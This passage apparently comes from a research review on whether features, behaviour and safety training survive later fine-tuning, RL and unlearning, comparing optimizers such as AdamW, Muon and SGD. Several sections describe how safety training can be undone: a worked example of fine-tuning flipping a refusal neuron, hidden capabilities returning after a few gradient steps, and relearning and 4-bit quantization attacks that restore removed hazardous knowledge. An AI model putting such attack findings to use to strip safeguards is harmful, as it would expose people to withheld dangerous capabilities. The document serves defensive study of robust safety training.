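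Moving the weights of two pretrained models the same distance can raise their losses by different amounts. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every weight matrix, scaled to a fixed fraction of the matrix's size. At all 36 combinations of model size and data budget, it took more noise to raise the loss by a given amount in the AdamW models than in the Muon models, typically 1.4 times as much. Under the quadratic formula, that means the Muon models had about twice the average curvature, relative to the size of their weights. Watts and colleagues likewise found that SAM reduced forgetting by making the loss flatter in the direction of fine-tuning, not by shortening the distance the weights moved.

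## Whether features and trained behaviour survive later training

Developers train language models in stages, and a later stage can undo what a model learned in an earlier one. Saying that something "persists" can mean three things, and one can be true when another is false. The weights may stay close to their earlier values. The internal features may stay the same, so that the same directions still represent the same properties. Or the model may keep behaving as it did.

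Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the score of one output neuron is positive. The neuron takes 10,000 activations as input, each +1 or −1, through weights of typical size 1, and a dangerous request gives it a score of 50. Fine-tuning then shifts each of these weights by 0.01 in the direction opposite to the sign of its activation. The score falls by $10{,}000\times0.01=100$, to −50, so the model now complies, even though the neuron's weights have moved only 1% in straight-line distance and its input activations haven't changed.

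Conversely, rotating a model's residual stream, as described earlier, can change the weights a lot without changing the model's behaviour.

### Capabilities that come back

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on tasks defined by explicit rules, so they knew which capability to look for. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the capabilities a model already had. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made a capability look changed or missing. When they trained the model further on a task where the hidden capability was useful, it began using that capability again after a few gradient steps. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training in this way by fine-tuning it on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

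Fast recovery is good evidence that a capability survived only if a model that never had it learns much more slowly. Recovering in 10 steps shows that something useful was still there if the other model needs 1,000, but not if it also needs 10, because then the task is easy to learn from scratch.

Safety training can also prove durable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trains models for safety and then for helpfulness, and scores how much of the safety gain is left:

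$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ and $H$ are the training stages in order. If safety is 60 after helpfulness training alone, 90 after safety training alone and 84 after both, the persistence is 0.8. Most of the gain persisted in every model tested. In the opposite order, the models ended up much like ones trained only for safety, so the helpfulness gains mostly didn't persist.

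This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' findings. Training for helpfulness may put little pressure on a model to act unsafely, while a task that rewards the hidden capability trains directly against the wrapper. Both studies compared kinds of training, not optimizers.

### The same dictionary before and after chat training

A more direct way to check whether features survive is to train a sparse autoencoder on one version of a model and use it on another. In 2024, interpretability researchers did this with base models and the chat models made from them. They replaced a middle layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. These are their results for Mistral-7B.

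| Autoencoder trained on | Used on | Loss before | Loss after | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 1.51 | 1.79 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |

The base model's dictionary did almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary, judging by the loss. The chat model's dictionary transferred clearly less well to the base model, so it would be too strong to say that the two models have the same features.

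The results exclude activations with extreme lengths, such as those on the token that starts a text. These were less than 1% of the total, but the transferred autoencoders couldn't reconstruct them. Kaul and colleagues also found their largest Adam-related outliers on the first token, so a model trained without such outliers might be easier to compare with its fine-tuned version, though nobody appears to have tried this.

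The dictionaries also failed to transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between its chat and base weights. Few observations link weight distance to the survival of features, and this one rests on a single model whose training differed in many ways. The follow-up *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that transfer depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned, and adds that some features may transfer even when the dictionary as a whole does poorly.

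A dictionary can transfer perfectly and still miss the important change. In the refusal example, the activations were identical before and after, so any autoencoder trained on them would show no change.

### Crosscoders and alignment training

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It gives each feature one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned model, so a researcher can see whether the feature kept its direction, turned, weakened or disappeared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses a flaw in this method. The pressure to use few features can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, which would exaggerate how much fine-tuning changed.

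*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare six methods of training models on human preferences, each applied to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six methods kept most of the original features but changed them in different ways. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rotated many of the shared features. ORPO, which adds a similar comparison to supervised training, weakened many of them. In two of the three models, both methods made it harder for a linear classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers using the activations.

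KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO left the most features shared with the original model, but the number of shared features didn't reflect how much ORPO hurt performance. On a conversation benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 before this training, 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO.

The high overlap is partly due to the study's design. Sinha and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16 on the attention matrices only, which left the features little room to change. They also trained separate autoencoders on just 200,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries were unreliable even with 25 times as many tokens, so these autoencoders' results for individual features deserve little weight. The study varied the training objective and did not compare optimizers.

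### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own answers and makes the rewarded ones, such as correct math solutions, more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each kind of training, counting methods such as DPO as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

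The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in each run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged.

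Much of this apparent persistence comes from how computers store weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.0156 needs about 60 Adam steps in the same direction before its stored value rises, while a weight of 0.0001 can change after one step.

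Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test suited to this format and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms this gap. But when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with 32-bit numbers and got equally good models with no sparsity. Training therefore often does push the "unchanged" weights, but by too little to register.

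Zhu and colleagues found that runs with different data and RL methods changed overlapping sets of weights, and that the overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the model without changing its function. They argue that the structure of the pretrained weights, and not just rounding, influences which weights visibly change. However, rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and therefore which updates survive rounding.

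### Does Adam cause the sparsity?

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by running the same RL training with different optimizers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on math. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, with answers limited to roughly 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Optimizer | Weights unchanged | Score, shorter answers | Score, longer answers |
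|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.3% | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | 86.5% | 57.5 | 71.1 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 99.99% | 47.1 | 67.3 |

Adam doesn't cause the sparsity, since SGD's updates were far sparser. SGD also matched AdamW's scores, although it works poorly for pretraining language models. The pattern held with another RL method and in a longer, 500-step run, where 99.8% of the weights were unchanged with SGD and 86.7% with AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase, because it divides each update by the weight's typical gradient size. This fits the results, since RMSProp also does this division and SGD with momentum doesn't.

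The step sizes may explain part of the difference. AdamW's division gave most weights an effective learning rate between 1 and 10, while SGD's was 0.1. For the same gradient, AdamW moved most weights 10 to 100 times as far per step. SGD reached a similar reward with a learning rate of 1, and counting the unchanged weights at that rate would make the comparison fairer. The study measured reasoning and coding but not forgetting, so it doesn't show that SGD's sparser changes preserve more of the original model.

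### Forgetting follows the outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under RL and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, RL preserved older abilities much better.

They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ give to each answer $y$:

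$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

averaged over prompts from the new task. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training shifts the split to 80/20, the divergence is 0.22.

One experiment compared predictors of forgetting in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones and could forget how to recognize clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and two measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. In the experiments with language models, KL explained 71%. The amount of change in the weights or activations was therefore a poor guide to whether old behavior survived.

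RL keeps the divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If RL raises the probabilities of A and B in proportion until the model is always correct, it will give A 83% of the time and B 17%. Supervised training on data where the answer is always B leads to 100% B, which is just as correct but much further from the original. Supervised training can also keep the divergence small. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image network on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than it did with RL.

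These experiments compared training methods, but *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) varies the optimizer during RL. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, Muon changed more weights than AdamW and spread the changes over more singular directions. Yet in models with 1.2 billion parameters, forgetting of earlier supervised training rose with KL divergence similarly for both optimizers. Using the pretraining optimizer modestly reduced forgetting of pretraining text at a given divergence, consistent with the matching effect Liu and colleagues reported. The relation between divergence and forgetting was weaker in Qwen3 models, where larger divergence usually accompanied lower scores on six older tasks but didn't clearly predict losses.

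An optimizer can change many more weights without causing more forgetting, so there is less reason to expect SGD's sparse RL updates to protect old abilities.

### Optimizers and unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as the text of copyrighted books or information useful for building weapons, while keeping its other abilities. To test whether the knowledge is gone, researchers often fine-tune the model briefly on a small part of the removed material and see how much returns.

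In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the optimizer used for unlearning affects how well the unlearning survives later changes to the model. They removed the Harry Potter books from one 7-billion-parameter model and BBC news articles from another. They then tried to undo the unlearning by storing the weights with 4 bits each and, in the book experiments, by retraining on the removed text for 100 steps. They also removed hazardous biology knowledge from a third model and retrained it on 40 examples.

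Adam was the baseline. Two of the alternatives, signSGD and signAdam, use only the signs of the update. Another was a zeroth-order method, which never computes a gradient. It measures the loss $f$ at two points on either side of the current weights $w$, along a random direction $u$, and uses the difference:

$$\frac{f(w+\mu u)-f(w-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u .$$

Lang and colleagues average several of these estimates. Each estimate samples the loss a short distance $\mu$ from the current weights, so the method in effect minimizes a smoothed version of the loss. It should therefore favor solutions that still work after small changes to the weights.

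The sign-based methods held up better than Adam under 4-bit storage, but only occasionally under retraining. The zeroth-order method removed less knowledge at first, but less of what it removed came back. A hybrid that alternated between Adam and the zeroth-order method removed knowledge well and held up better than Adam under both 4-bit storage and retraining.

Lang and colleagues also blended the weights of differently trained models in varying proportions. Blends of the Adam model with either sign-based model behaved consistently, which suggests that those methods reached the same loss basin. Blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not, so the zeroth-order method probably reached a different basin.

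The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, though. In the biology experiment, Adam ran for 150 steps, while the zeroth-order and hybrid methods ran for 400 and were tuned over a range that included higher learning rates. Some of the resistance may also come from general damage to the model. Before unlearning, the model averaged 53.3 on three general benchmarks. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the dangerous material, it averaged 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order method. With NPO, a second unlearning method, the order reversed, and the averages were 33.1 with Adam, 35.9 with the hybrid and 41.1 with the zeroth-order method.

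The 4-bit test is the clearest case of a small weight change failing to last. Suppose the storage levels are 0.01 apart and include 0.025. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.021 to 0.022, simple rounding takes both values to 0.025, and the change is lost. Lang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more resistant to this loss, as expected if larger changes survive rounding. They attribute the advantage of sign-based methods to their tolerance of noise from compressing the update. But compressing an update doesn't place the weights on the storage levels, so that explanation is incomplete.

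Flatness may matter as much as distance. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) finds that sharpness-aware minimization, which reduced forgetting after pretraining, also makes unlearned knowledge harder to restore. A flat region seems to protect whatever change training made there, including the removal of knowledge. How well an optimizer removes knowledge is a poor guide to durability. *SOUL* (2024) reports better unlearning with second-order optimizers, which also use curvature, but Lang and colleagues found that one of these, Sophia, held up worst under 4-bit storage.

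### From nearby weights to lasting traits

These findings suggest a safety risk in fine-tuning that stays near the pretrained weights. Such fine-tuning leaves most old features in place, so it would preserve dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones such as general knowledge. It would only suppress the dangerous ones, and a little more training could bring them back. A refusal learned during fine-tuning would then be more fragile than the knowledge it is meant to withhold.

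Researchers have tested only some steps of this argument with different optimizers.

| Step | Closest evidence | Optimizer varied? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer affects how far fine-tuning moves the weights | Qu and colleagues' distances for Adam and Muon | Yes, but the order depends on the task and method |
| Staying closer preserves more features | The failed transfer on Gemma 2B | No |
| Surviving features preserve wanted behavior | Sinha and colleagues' KTO and ORPO models, which count against it | No |
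| Surviving capabilities let unwanted behavior return | Jain and colleagues' revived capabilities | No |
| The optimizer affects how easily removed knowledge returns | Lang and colleagues' retraining attacks | Yes, but not with plain SGD, Muon or Shampoo |

The weakest step in the argument is from weights to features. If the distance the weights move doesn't determine which features survive, we could infer little about safety from even a large effect of the optimizer on that distance. One experiment could test most of the argument. Researchers would remove the same knowledge from copies of one model with SGD, AdamW and Muon, stopping each run at the same level of removal and general ability. They would then measure how far the weights moved, compare features with a crosscoder, and count the retraining steps needed to bring the knowledge back. A model that never had the knowledge would provide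 the baseline for relearning.
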